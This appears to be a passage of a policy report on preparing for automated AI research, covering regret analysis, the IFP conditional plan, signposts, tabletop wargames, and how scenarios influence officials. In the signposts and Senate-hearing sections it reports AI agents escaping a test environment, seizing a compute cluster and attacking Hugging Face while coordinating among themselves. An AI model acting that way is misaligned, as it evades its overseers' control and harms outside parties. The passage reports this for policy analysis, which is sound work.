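| Halt now | 40 (50) | 70 (0) | 70 (0) | 50 |

The minimax-regret rule selects the policy with the smallest maximum regret. Here that policy is preparing, which is never more than 25 points below the best choice. A government using this rule would know in advance that its policy would turn out to be second best.

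This rule is useful when people can't agree on probabilities, but it ignores whatever they do know about how likely each future is. If the two futures with earlier automation are equally likely, halting has a higher average score than preparing whenever the chance of no automation before 2045 is below about 30%. Someone who considers late automation very unlikely therefore has good reason to reject the cautious compromise of preparing.

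Adding an option that won't be chosen can also change which policy the rule selects. Suppose planners add a reckless policy that scores 100 if automation comes by 2028, 10 if it comes after 2045, and 20 if it comes in between. It has a regret of 80, so it won't be chosen. But it raises the best available score in the 2028 future, so preparing now has a regret of 55 there, while the largest regret from halting is still 50. The rule now selects halting, although the results of halting and preparing haven't changed. Regret is therefore most useful for showing where a policy does badly, and less reliable for making the final choice.

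### The Institute for Progress's conditional plan

In August 2026, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) proposed a plan similar to the middle row in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, written for the Institute for Progress (IFP). They suggest that the United States prepare now and slow the riskiest research only if necessary. A month earlier, AI company employees had asked governments to prepare to pace AI development.

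The plan is for the government to specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff from that research to other work, such as serving customers, developing new applications, making models safer, or helping society withstand the effects of new AI. IFP says AI could still improve much faster under the plan than it does today, and compares this with the alternative of a badly designed emergency measure such as a ban on data centres.

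Conditional thresholds could also make agreement easier. A sceptic who thinks AI will never speed up research much should expect a high threshold to impose almost no burden, because no company would reach it. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion gets a response prepared in advance. They still have to agree on where to set the threshold and who measures it, but they don't first have to agree on how much AI will speed up research.

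Fist and colleagues set five criteria for the preparatory steps. Each step should target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm and slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. It should be cheap or bring clear benefits even if automated research never becomes dangerous. It should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries, and it should not create a regulator that people are likely to misuse. They found 23 steps that meet these criteria.

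| Area | Steps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 2 | Laws on incident reports and protection for whistleblowers |
| Government capacity | 3 | At least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal AI office |
| Risk management | 1 | CAISI guidelines for rapid improvement in AI |
| Verification | 6 | A fully verifiable data centre |
| Resilience | 2 | Investment in cyber and biological defences |
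| Competition with China | 7 | Stronger controls on chips and chipmaking equipment |
| Diplomacy | 2 | Joint work with China on guidelines and verification |

Thirteen of the 23 steps concern verification or competition with China. Fist and colleagues want a larger American lead so that the government has more time and a stronger position in negotiations. That fits Plan A, where China signs partly because it is behind. But the competition steps are also the most likely to backfire. If Chinese leaders took export controls as proof that the United States meant to contain them, they might invest more in their own chips and refuse inspections. A government should be more confident in the verification steps than in the export controls, even though both are listed as low-regret.

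"Low-regret" has a narrower meaning here than in the table of invented scores. The criterion that steps be cheap or useful limits regret if automated research turns out to be harmless, but not if research accelerates in 2028 while the government has a better-funded office and no power to act. Fist and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the risk of bad regulation, so they recommend preparing without committing the government to slow anything down. This is sensible if several years remain, but on Kokotajlo's timeline the government would also have to decide soon how the thresholds would work.

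### Choosing signposts

A good signpost would change people's forecasts. If an official gives rapid acceleration a 20% chance today but would give it 60% if AI passed a certain test, that test is worth watching. If passing it would raise the estimate only to 22%, another test would be more useful.

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) tried this approach with eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. Participants estimated, for instance, how likely they would consider a more than threefold acceleration of AI progress if AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027. At three times the earlier pace, AI would improve as much each year as it did from before ChatGPT to the release of GPT-5. The group was too small to settle which tests matter, but the same questions could help a government choose its thresholds.

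The acceleration itself would be the most direct signpost, but it is difficult to measure. Companies can more easily count how much they use AI. OpenAI (2026) reports that by mid-August its median researcher, ranked by use of AI agents, was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices it charges customers, or more than $150,000 over 250 working days. The researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 worth a day. These numbers show that agents have become part of ordinary research, but use could rise because the agents are productive, because they waste effort, or because researchers are giving them larger experiments. A dollar threshold would also represent a different amount of use whenever prices changed.

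Companies could instead test for specified abilities. Google DeepMind has one critical capability level for AI that automates machine-learning research and another for AI that accelerates it. FutureSearch (2026) notes that the company listed both as "not reached" for its Gemini 4 Argon model. In October FutureSearch estimated about a 31% chance that Google DeepMind would report crossing at least one of them by the end of 2027. Such levels are closer to what a government wants to know. But if crossing one would force a company to move its staff and chips, the company would have a reason to interpret the results as falling short, so outsiders would need to check them.

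Officials also need different signposts for different timelines. Measures of research automation would give warning of an early takeoff. If automation seemed decades away, officials should also watch how many advanced chips China can make without foreign equipment, and how small a cluster can train a dangerous model. From those signs, they could tell when Plan A's inspections were about to stop working.

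#### Whether the signs would come too late

On the baseline timeline, if a government waited for an R&D multiplier of 5 and then needed nine months to confirm the figure, pass a law and enforce it, the multiplier would have reached 250 by the time the government acted. The FRONTIER Act, a proposed US law, would speed up one kind of warning by requiring companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but it would not shorten debate in Congress.

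Lower thresholds would give earlier warning but also more false alarms in futures where research never accelerates. Governments could respond to weak signs with minor measures and reserve major ones for strong signs. For example, heavy use of agents could trigger outside audits, while a verified threefold acceleration could trigger limits on research. Congress could also approve the response beforehand, so that it took effect without another vote. That would save months, but it would give a lot of power to the people who determine whether the threshold has been met.

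Officials may also see a sign and do nothing. IFP reports that in July 2026, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A year earlier, such an event would have seemed a good signpost for loss of control. But no government had committed to act on it, and AI companies went on training new models.

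Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the AI security company Gladstone AI, expect that it would take a disaster for the United States and China to agree to a pause. In an interview with Shapira, *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris imagined an incident in which 93 million people lose power for a month and two million die, after which Trump meets Xi directly. He ruled out a formal treaty because the Senate would have to ratify it. He also said the United States does not yet have the technology to verify with confidence that China had stopped. If the disaster came before that technology was ready, the two presidents could agree to a pause within days, but neither would have a good way to check that the other was keeping it.

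## Playing the plan out in exercises

In a written scenario, the author decides what everyone does, so Beijing accepts a training pause if the author thinks it would. In a tabletop exercise, different people play the decision makers, and the person playing China can refuse, demand American algorithms first, or sign and then cheat. An exercise can therefore test a plan against opponents who pursue their own goals and may be cleverer than its author expected.

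### How an exercise runs

The organisers assign roles, such as the US president, the Chinese leader and the head of an AI company, and a facilitator describes the opening situation. Play proceeds in turns, each representing anything from a few hours to two years. During a turn the players confer, bargain and choose their actions, sometimes in secret. Someone then decides what those actions lead to, a step known as adjudication. In the debrief, the players drop their roles and discuss why they acted as they did.

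The way players' moves are adjudicated can determine how an exercise ends. Suppose American officials order a company to stop training, the company carries on in secret, and Chinese hackers attack it. Somebody has to rule on whether the hackers get in, what they steal and whether the officials find out. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to make these rulings. In simple exercises, the facilitator decides. If players might doubt the facilitator's objectivity, the organisers can appoint separate referees, known as a white cell. In a matrix game, the result depends partly on the resources each side has committed. Dice rolls can be used to settle whatever remains uncertain.

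Longer games give more detail but take much more work. In a decision game, players spend an hour or two answering questions about a prompt, and their answers need not change the story. A full-scale wargame can last more than a week and take over a year to plan. Most exercises about AI take a few hours, which is about as much time as senior officials will give.

### RAND's crisis meetings

RAND calls its series of exercises "Day After AGI", where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. When the first report came out in October 2025, Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the number of runs in the hundreds.

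In the standard version, 10 to 16 people spend two hours as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. The facilitator plays the national security advisor. The crisis happens 12 to 18 months from now in a world otherwise much like the present. An expert briefs the players, who discuss options from their imaginary staffs and recommend a response. Then the crisis develops, usually for the worse, and they meet again. Players need no preparation, so it is easy to repeat a scenario with new groups. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) argue that the US government will probably make much of its AI policy in response to crises, so it should at least rehearse them.

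#### Robot Insurgency

RAND ran this scenario four times in 2025. A cyberattack hits vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later, the government learns that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls. They have spread through the world's networks and begun taking over factories.

Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former US officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Eleven of the 17 officials played in the fourth run. The third run had only one official, and nine of its 12 players were junior analysts.

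Every group wanted to know who was responsible, because the best responses to different attackers were incompatible. The players would treat a Chinese attack as an act of war and move to prevent Chinese action around Taiwan. After a terrorist attack, they would want a broad coalition that included China. Against a rogue AI, they would need China's help immediately to lock down networks. The players also looked for measures that made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening critical infrastructure's defences.

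Attribution would be just as important under Plan A. If a rogue AI sabotaged American data centres in 2033 and Washington blamed Beijing, the deal could collapse even though both governments had kept it.

In the second turn, all four groups wanted to attack the AI but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. All four agreed that they would need cooperation from other countries, including China, and that a back channel to Beijing would help if one already existed. Two groups also discussed the public's role but couldn't agree on it. Some players wanted civilians to destroy machines that might be dangerous, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment the country needed.

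The players also found that the government lacked basic preparations. They didn't know which systems to shut down first, or how to work with the companies that owned them. They wanted backups for finance, food and health care, and a team that could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI, perhaps with help from AI companies. One group realised that the AI would probably have compromised the communications they needed to coordinate any of this.

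#### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario closer to Plan A's starting point. In it, US intelligence learns that China will spend $200 billion trying to build AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company announces that it has built something it considers AGI and asks for government support.

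Players had to judge whether to believe either claim. They wanted the government to be able to assess such claims itself, and to have an agreed way of working with AI companies before it needed one. They often suggested capital investment and looser energy rules to speed up American companies. Some also suggested giving companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

The players disagreed about China. Those who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted aggressive action, even if that meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about AI's dangers were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. Plan A needs a president who listens to the second group. The exercise suggests that an alarming briefing won't be enough to make a president do so, because officials can draw opposite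 conclusions from the same facts.

#### Later exercises in the series

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs of an exercise with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. They disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people likely to misuse them.

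RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian institute Mila ran table-top exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, report that 15 to 20 senior officials in each country played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the government had funded, for cyberattacks. Acting against the developer meant admitting a mistake, and the officials had to rely on the developer's account of the risks. In the second turn, an equally capable model with few safeguards became available for anyone to download, so the government's influence over the first developer no longer helped much.

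The officials had no agreed thresholds for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one. This supports choosing signposts and responses in advance. The officials also found international negotiations too slow to help during the crisis.

All these exercises are limited as tests of a plan because the opponents are scripted and all the players are on the same side. RAND can learn what officials would want to do, but not whether China would reject their offer. The notetakers also look specifically for missing capabilities and response plans, so it isn't surprising that the reports list many. The individual items are therefore more informative than the general conclusion that governments are unprepared.

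### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising, a game that researchers in Cambridge and Oxford developed, has opposing teams. Two represent the United States and China, and two represent technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. In each turn, which covers two years, every team chooses up to two policy actions and decides what research to do, without knowing what the others have chosen. Teams can also keep their choices secret. They have budgets and three kinds of power (soft, hard and cyber), which help determine whether their actions succeed.

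The research leads towards "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Any team that builds it has to roll dice to find out whether it is safe. Each team has its own victory conditions, but all the teams can lose together.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed 43 games that three of them had facilitated between September 2020 and July 2024. Many of the patterns they found are obviously connected to the games' rules.

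| Recurring pattern | Example | Rule that may encourage it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies race | They leave safety research until the end | Companies pull ahead unless governments act early |
| The side that is behind attacks | China and Tencent hack Alphabet to stop its project | States can win by building up military or cyber power |
| Agreements fail | A company signs a treaty and continues the research in secret | The facilitator privately asks each party whether it will cheat |
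| China takes over its companies more easily | Tencent becomes part of the state, while Microsoft enters a partnership | American takeovers face extra checks that represent Congress and the courts |
| American policy changes suddenly | A new president abandons earlier agreements | Dice help decide an election every two turns |

The game also scores global stability, which starts at 7 out of 10 and typically falls to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, mainly because governments respond to problems after they appear. In about a third of the most recent games, competition for computing power led China to seize Taiwan's chip factories, slowing Western companies but not stopping them.

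In a 2024 preprint, Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded that good outcomes almost always require coordination between actors with strong incentives to compete. The best chance of a good outcome came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several years and then agreed on strict verification. Rushed negotiations near the end usually failed. This is evidence against relying on a disaster to bring two presidents together, though late talks in the game happen when one side is about to win, which makes agreement especially hard.

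Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly. The facilitator then asked each party in private whether it would comply, and made cheating harder the more effort the players had put into verification. Usually at least one team with substantial research resources cheated anyway. Plan A expects much stronger verification, but these players quickly looked for a way around the deal.

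No team ever delayed releasing radically transformative AI because of safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered the choice in almost every game. This is discouraging for Plan C, which relies on a company to give up part of its lead. In at least 25 of the 43 games, most of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training for such work, so they knew about the danger. But teams often reached this level of AI only on the final turn, when a delay would have meant giving up any chance to win, whereas the heads of real companies would also have to think about the months afterward.

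#### What its authors admit

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge limits to this evidence. The three facilitators helped design the game, ruled on the players' actions and wrote the paper, so they may have pushed the stories in particular directions. They compared notes as they went, so their impressions aren't independent. They completed a standard record for only 17 of the 43 games, and much of the rest depends on memory and on reports they wrote for some clients.

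Most players joined through word of mouth. Half the games took place in Britain, and five were at conferences of the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in AI risk. Many players were much more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones, although they grew more confident in their roles over the years. They usually portrayed China as careful about safety and more consistent than the United States, which may reflect how Western players imagine China. Even American players had trouble switching from a Democratic president to a Republican one.

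The designers also made technology advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, to get players to take rapid progress seriously. Real progress was later closer to the game's pace than to their forecasts. The review leaves out games from 2023 onwards that used a new "policy tree" based on research into AI governance. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that players in government roles struggled to invent effective regulations, but those players might have done better with the policy tree.

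### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, written for *AI 2027*, describes a four-hour exercise for eight to 14 people. The exercise begins in the scenario's April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. The group chose this date because it was the last point in the story that felt anything like a robust prediction. After that, governments would start to consider extreme measures.

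By then the group had run the exercise more than 30 times. Most games ended in superintelligence. All of them had cyberattacks, some had an invasion of Taiwan, and a few ended in world war. In some, governments did so little that the leading company took power.

*AI 2027* drew on more than a dozen of these exercises, involving hundreds of people. Players suggested reactions that the scenario might otherwise have lacked. But the exercises can't independently confirm the scenario, because players who start with a stolen model and a close race have already accepted much of its argument.

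The exercise also includes a player who acts as the AI. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the researcher Steven Adler describes taking this role at a table of about a dozen people, who included a president, a chief of staff and one man representing the whole AI safety community. Each 30-minute round covered a few months. Adler rolled dice to determine the AI's values and got an AI that would put its own survival before the good of humanity. Players who beat the AI in the game have only beaten a human, and Adler points out that no human can come up with the plans a superintelligence would.

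One player has described two later variants, each with a different government acting wisely. In the first, an unusually alarmed and competent American government led an international pause, much as in Plan A, and the humans won easily. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil were afraid to support it against the United States. In the second, China had the wise government, everyone else behaved as usual, and the AI systems won easily. China had little to offer an American government that was ahead and didn't fear a takeover. Kokotajlo thought China could have pressed harder for a deal, but the game began only about nine months before superintelligence.

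Two games are weak evidence, and the first assumed a wise president, which critics doubt there would be. Still, the contrast between the games suggests that Plan A needs a willing American government and that China probably couldn't start the process instead.

In the second variant, missiles also destroyed data centres that held much of the world's computing power. Taiwan became more important, because a month of its chip production was now much larger relative to the computing power that remained. The same would happen if governments carried out Plan A's threat to destroy data centres but left the chip factories standing.

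#### A campaign strategy that failed in play

Nineteen leaders of the animal welfare movement met in Warsaw in September 2025 to play a version of this exercise. Sentient Futures' *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes the three-hour game, which was set in January 2029 at the start and opened with China exporting an AI system for raising caged chickens cheaply.

The advocates campaigned against the system in several parts of Africa, but consumers cared more about price and availability. Vegan employees at a leading AI company then went on strike over the use of its technology in farming. The strike worked until the exercise's organisers announced that American companies had built AGI. The company no longer needed the strikers, and the US government ordered it to fire them. The government also revoked some groups' nonprofit status, but the movement survived, partly because its organisations had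 formed a coalition early on.

The strike's failure is the most useful result, because its cause would also exist outside the game. Employees have leverage only while their employer needs them, so people who hope that staff at AI companies will slow AI development by quitting should want them to quit before the automated coder arrives.

Other results are weaker evidence. One player said the animal groups were "woefully underprepared", so better strategies might have achieved more. Every run of the animal game ended with the United States and China close to war, but Sentient Futures had adapted the game from the AI Futures Project's exercise, which is mainly about conflict between the two countries. The organisers said that next time they would make players spend more of their actions on animals.

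### How much a few games can prove

An event that happens in half of all games has a one-in-16 chance of never appearing in four games. In 43 games, even an event that happens a tenth of the time would almost certainly appear at least once. No Intelligence Rising team ever delayed for safety, which is therefore evidence that such players rarely do so under those rules. Another thousand games with the same kinds of players and incentives would make that estimate more precise, but they still wouldn't show how likely a real company is to delay.

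The number of games that end in war is also not an estimate of how likely war is. Organisers choose dangerous starting points because quiet ones would waste the players' time. Players know that nobody will die, and some enjoy a dramatic ending. A facilitator who has only minutes to rule on a complicated move may also choose the result that keeps the game going. One person who had played the AI Futures Project's exercise wanted the responses to players' creative strategies to be more realistic than a game master could improvise.

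Exercises are better at finding ways a plan could fail than at showing that it would work. If a Chinese player hides chips by a method the inspectors hadn't considered, one game is enough to make planners investigate it. They can then ask engineers whether the method would work, so they don't have to trust the game. A plan's success in a game is harder to interpret, since it may have worked only because no player thought of the attack that would defeat it.

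Organisers could learn more by repeating a game with one change. Smith and colleagues suggest running Robot Insurgency again with players who can quickly identify the attacker, or who have a prepared response plan to criticise. For Plan A, one set of groups could play the 2029 negotiations with working inspection equipment and another set without it. If both sets reached a deal equally often, the equipment might matter less to reaching one than its supporters think. The organisers would need many groups, assigned at random so that the diplomats didn't all end up playing the same version.

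### Language models as players

Language models could make exercises much easier to repeat. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes a platform where language models play open-ended war games. The platform can automate several parts of a game and works with different models.

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports on a test by the National Security Institute at George Mason University. In November 2025, 15 NATO defence attachés and other senior military representatives played against ChatGPT 4.0, which played Russia. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform had anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard under military escort. The game had five turns and covered about a day. The model's instructions weighted Russian institutions and priorities and penalized risky escalation.

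The model was a capable opponent. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard ships, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression. The attachés split over whether to keep pressing or hold back. Wolfe concludes that such a model could help test whether an alliance stays united under pressure.

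But specialists on Russia found it too logical and measured. It never made a nuclear threat or did anything out of wounded pride, and it kept escalating in small steps whatever NATO did. It once proposed an environmental conference that served no obvious Russian goal. It also tended to describe what a move would achieve without explaining why it had rejected the alternatives, so the attachés had trouble working out what Russia wanted.

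ChatGPT 4.0 was already an old model, and a newer one might play better. But some of the trouble came from the instructions, which penalised escalation and treated Russia as a set of institutions, with no profile of Putin's personality. Wolfe recommends adding that profile, a clear objective and a record of the options the model considers each turn.

Planners who used a model to play China in Plan A would face the same difficulty. They would have to tell the model how much Beijing fears losing the race and resents inspections, and those instructions could largely determine whether China signs in the game. Running the game 10,000 times would show how the result depends on these assumptions, but the planners would still need evidence about China to choose among them.

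## What scenarios have done for governments, and where they mislead

AI scenarios have reached an American vice president, a Senate subcommittee and several government offices, but it is hard to show that they have changed a decision. Someone would have to identify a decision officials made, show that a scenario influenced it, and give a reason to think they would have decided differently without it. In most cases, the public evidence shows only that an important person read a scenario or listened to its author.

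### A vice president reads *AI 2027*

JD Vance is the most senior official known to have read *AI 2027*. He said in 2025 that he had read it and was worried, according to tportal's Croatian news report *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report that draws on the Guardian, says only that he appeared to refer to it in a May 2025 interview.

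The interviewer, the columnist Ross Douthat, asked whether the US government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Some of the scenario's supporters were pleased that a vice president had treated a pause as a possibility. But his reason for doubting one was the same fear of China that *AI 2027* warns could push leaders into using AI they can't control. Two months later, the administration published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*.

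### The Senate hearing

In his Senate testimony on 30 September 2026, Kokotajlo called for moving computing power away from AI research and for far more openness about what happens inside AI companies. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Kokotajlo said this was one of several such incidents. OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of them, with six days on site. Kokotajlo compared this to investigating a death at Jurassic Park without being able to ask about the other dinosaur escapes. The government could grant both requests without the deal with China that Plan A depends on.

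Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that Senator Gary Peters worried the United States would fall behind if China didn't adopt similar limits, and that Senator Joni Ernst said China wouldn't pause if the United States did. Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that China, which restricts the internet so severely, would let AI agents operate unchecked. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that the hearing ended without agreement on next steps.

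The July attack probably did more than any scenario to bring about this hearing. METR's president, Chris Painter, told the senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the attack.

Lawmakers' proposals also responded to the attack. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, wants companies to be liable for harm done by recklessly designed agents. The AI Futures Project had used a liability law as its example of a policy that misses the main problem. *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, an article on the website of Ted Lieu's office, describes a bill that would let officials order companies to shut down dangerous models. New York's city council was considering its own "kill switch" when Kokotajlo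 addressed it in October, according to Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*. *AI 2027* probably helped get Kokotajlo invited, but none of these proposals resembles the plan he recommends.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, AI company employees published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026), and a later count was 1,324 (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

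The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They didn't ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Fortune that they wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself. A company that slows down alone loses ground to less careful rivals, a problem that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes as a prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI endorsed the signatories' aim, saying in a statement quoted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that AI development might at some point speed up so much that the world would need to pace it.

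Plan A, which came out 19 days before the letter and depends on the same kind of tools, may have been one of several influences on it. Anthropic had already argued in June that the world lacked the tools to pace AI development, and OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack a week before the letter. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Fortune that many things had probably contributed to a general unease.

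Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the letter was very encouraging. His interviewer noted that since the attack he had raised his odds of Plan A from 15% to 18% and cut his odds of an unrestrained race from 30% to 20%. He was less pleased by the time of the hearing, when he told the senators that Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk had all agreed on the need to pace the frontier but hadn't meaningfully done it.

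He also proposed testing whether they had by checking if progress towards automated research slowed at Anthropic and OpenAI. A company couldn't pass that test just by signing a letter, but it could pass by accident if research got harder, so auditors would also need to see how it used its computing power. The clearest slowdown so far was a pause in OpenAI's model training. Altman said the attack had forced the company to pause, Axios reports.

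### Official scenarios

Some governments have produced their own AI scenarios. In June 2026, the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) published *AI Scenarios 2030*, an updated set developed with the AI Security Institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its five futures are Slow Burn, Open Frontier, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. GO-Science hopes departments will use them as a shared baseline, and reports that officials across government tested policies against the earlier set.

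That earlier set, GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, deliberately left out new government interventions, so an official could add a policy to each future and ask what would change. In a prescriptive scenario like Plan A, the policy is already part of the story, so it is harder to compare with another. However, in a fast takeoff, what governments do would shape almost everything that followed, and a scenario that omits their reactions could become unrealistic within months.

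The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), which describes four scenarios ranging from stalled to accelerating AI progress. The OECD says the work contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026. The Centre for Future Generations also wrote its five scenarios for policymakers, but they aren't official EU work.

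Testing policies against a scenario is much more than reading one. But the test is useful only if a department changes a policy that fails. Departments seldom announce that they have done so.

### What followed Dark Winter

Even when governments do act, it is hard to credit a scenario for it, as one pandemic exercise shows. In June 2001, former senior officials met near Washington to play Dark Winter, in which terrorists release smallpox in the United States. According to Montgomery and Nelson's review of scenario work, published by the Brookings Institution, the exercise revealed that policymakers poorly understood biological attacks and had few ways to respond. Hospitals couldn't handle a surge of patients, and state and federal officials clashed.

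Within months of the Dark Winter exercise, the US government had begun buying enough smallpox vaccine for every American. But health officials had already ordered 40 million doses in 2000, and the attacks of 11 September and the anthrax letters came between the exercise and the larger order. Dark Winter probably helped officials decide what to buy, but the attacks gave them the money and urgency.

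The government then planned to vaccinate about 500,000 health workers against a disease that no longer existed in nature, but fewer than 40,000 took part. The problems that money couldn't quickly solve remained, and in 2020 Covid again filled hospitals and set states against the federal government. Planners who want AI verification should expect the same pattern, because a government can buy monitoring equipment in a crisis much more easily than it can settle who has the authority to act on an alarm.

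Fiction has sometimes influenced governments more clearly than official exercises have. Ronald Reagan asked about the security of America's nuclear command system after seeing the film *WarGames*, and about 15 months later he signed a directive on computer security. Bill Clinton increased spending on biodefence after reading the novel *The Cobra Event*, although Montgomery and Nelson note that its premise was biologically implausible. A story's influence on a decision is therefore not evidence that the story was realistic.

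### Why detail makes a story convincing

People often judge a detailed story more likely than a vague one, though every added detail makes it less likely. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in a 1983 paper. They described a woman called Linda, who was 31, outspoken and very bright, had studied philosophy, and as a student had cared deeply about discrimination. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second.

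That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. If 5% of women like Linda were bank tellers, at most 5% could be feminist bank tellers. The students seem to have judged how well each description fitted Linda rather than how often it would be true. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

Professional forecasters also gave a detailed scenario a higher probability than one of its parts. At a conference in Istanbul in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The invasion gave people a reason for the suspension, which made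 the suspension easier to believe.

An AI scenario gives reasons throughout for the events it describes, which can make them seem more likely. A reader might think it unlikely that the United States and China would sign a deal in 2029, but find it plausible after reading about the election, the frightening incidents and Beijing's fear of losing that lead up to it. The full scenario is less likely than the deal alone, because each of those developments also has to happen.

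Some psychologists question the fallacy, arguing that people take "probable" to mean something like "plausible". Errors also become much less common when the question is about numbers of people. To judge how likely the 2029 deal is, readers of a scenario can similarly imagine 100 possible versions of 2029 and count how many contain an election fought over AI, then how many of those also contain a deal.

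Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely, even without extra details. The AI Futures Project warns about this effect, which psychologists call the simulation heuristic. Before the 1976 presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. Afterwards, each group thought the candidate they had imagined winning was more likely to win. *AI 2040* came out of about a year spent imagining Plan A, which may have made Plan A seem more likely.

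#### Probabilities that add up to more than 100%

Writing several scenarios doesn't remove the problem. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock described experiments in which specialists worked through detailed futures for countries such as Canada, including ways Quebec might leave. As they considered more routes to each outcome, they raised its probability without lowering the others enough, so their totals could end up well above 100%.

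In an invented example, an expert gives Canada a 70% chance of staying together and a 30% chance of breaking up. She then considers three routes to a break-up, finds each fairly believable, and gives each 20%. That raises the chance of a break-up to 60%, but she still gives unity 70%, so her probabilities add up to 130%.

Tetlock found that the experts most willing to consider different points of view were especially prone to giving possible futures probabilities that added up to more than 100%. They are also the people an organiser would most want at a scenario workshop. A simple remedy is to have participants adjust their final probabilities until they total 100%. This won't make the numbers accurate, but it forces people to say which future they now consider less likely.

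### Evidence that scenarios help

Researchers have reported that scenario planning helped leaders develop more flexible strategies, consider more factors and trust one another more, according to Chermack and colleagues' 2026 introduction to a journal issue on the subject. In an experiment with management students, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found in 2013 that scenario planning made people less likely to change their choice when the same problem was described differently. That is an improvement in judgement, but the students were working on a business case, and the result may not apply to a president negotiating with China.

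Chermack and colleagues describe a case from NASA's Johnson Space Center. In 2005, its new director asked for a 20-year strategy. A team from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios, including one in which the centre would bring together the work of companies and other countries. At a retreat in 2006, the leaders rejected the scenarios, partly because they thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. They wrote their own, in which the centre stayed dominant.

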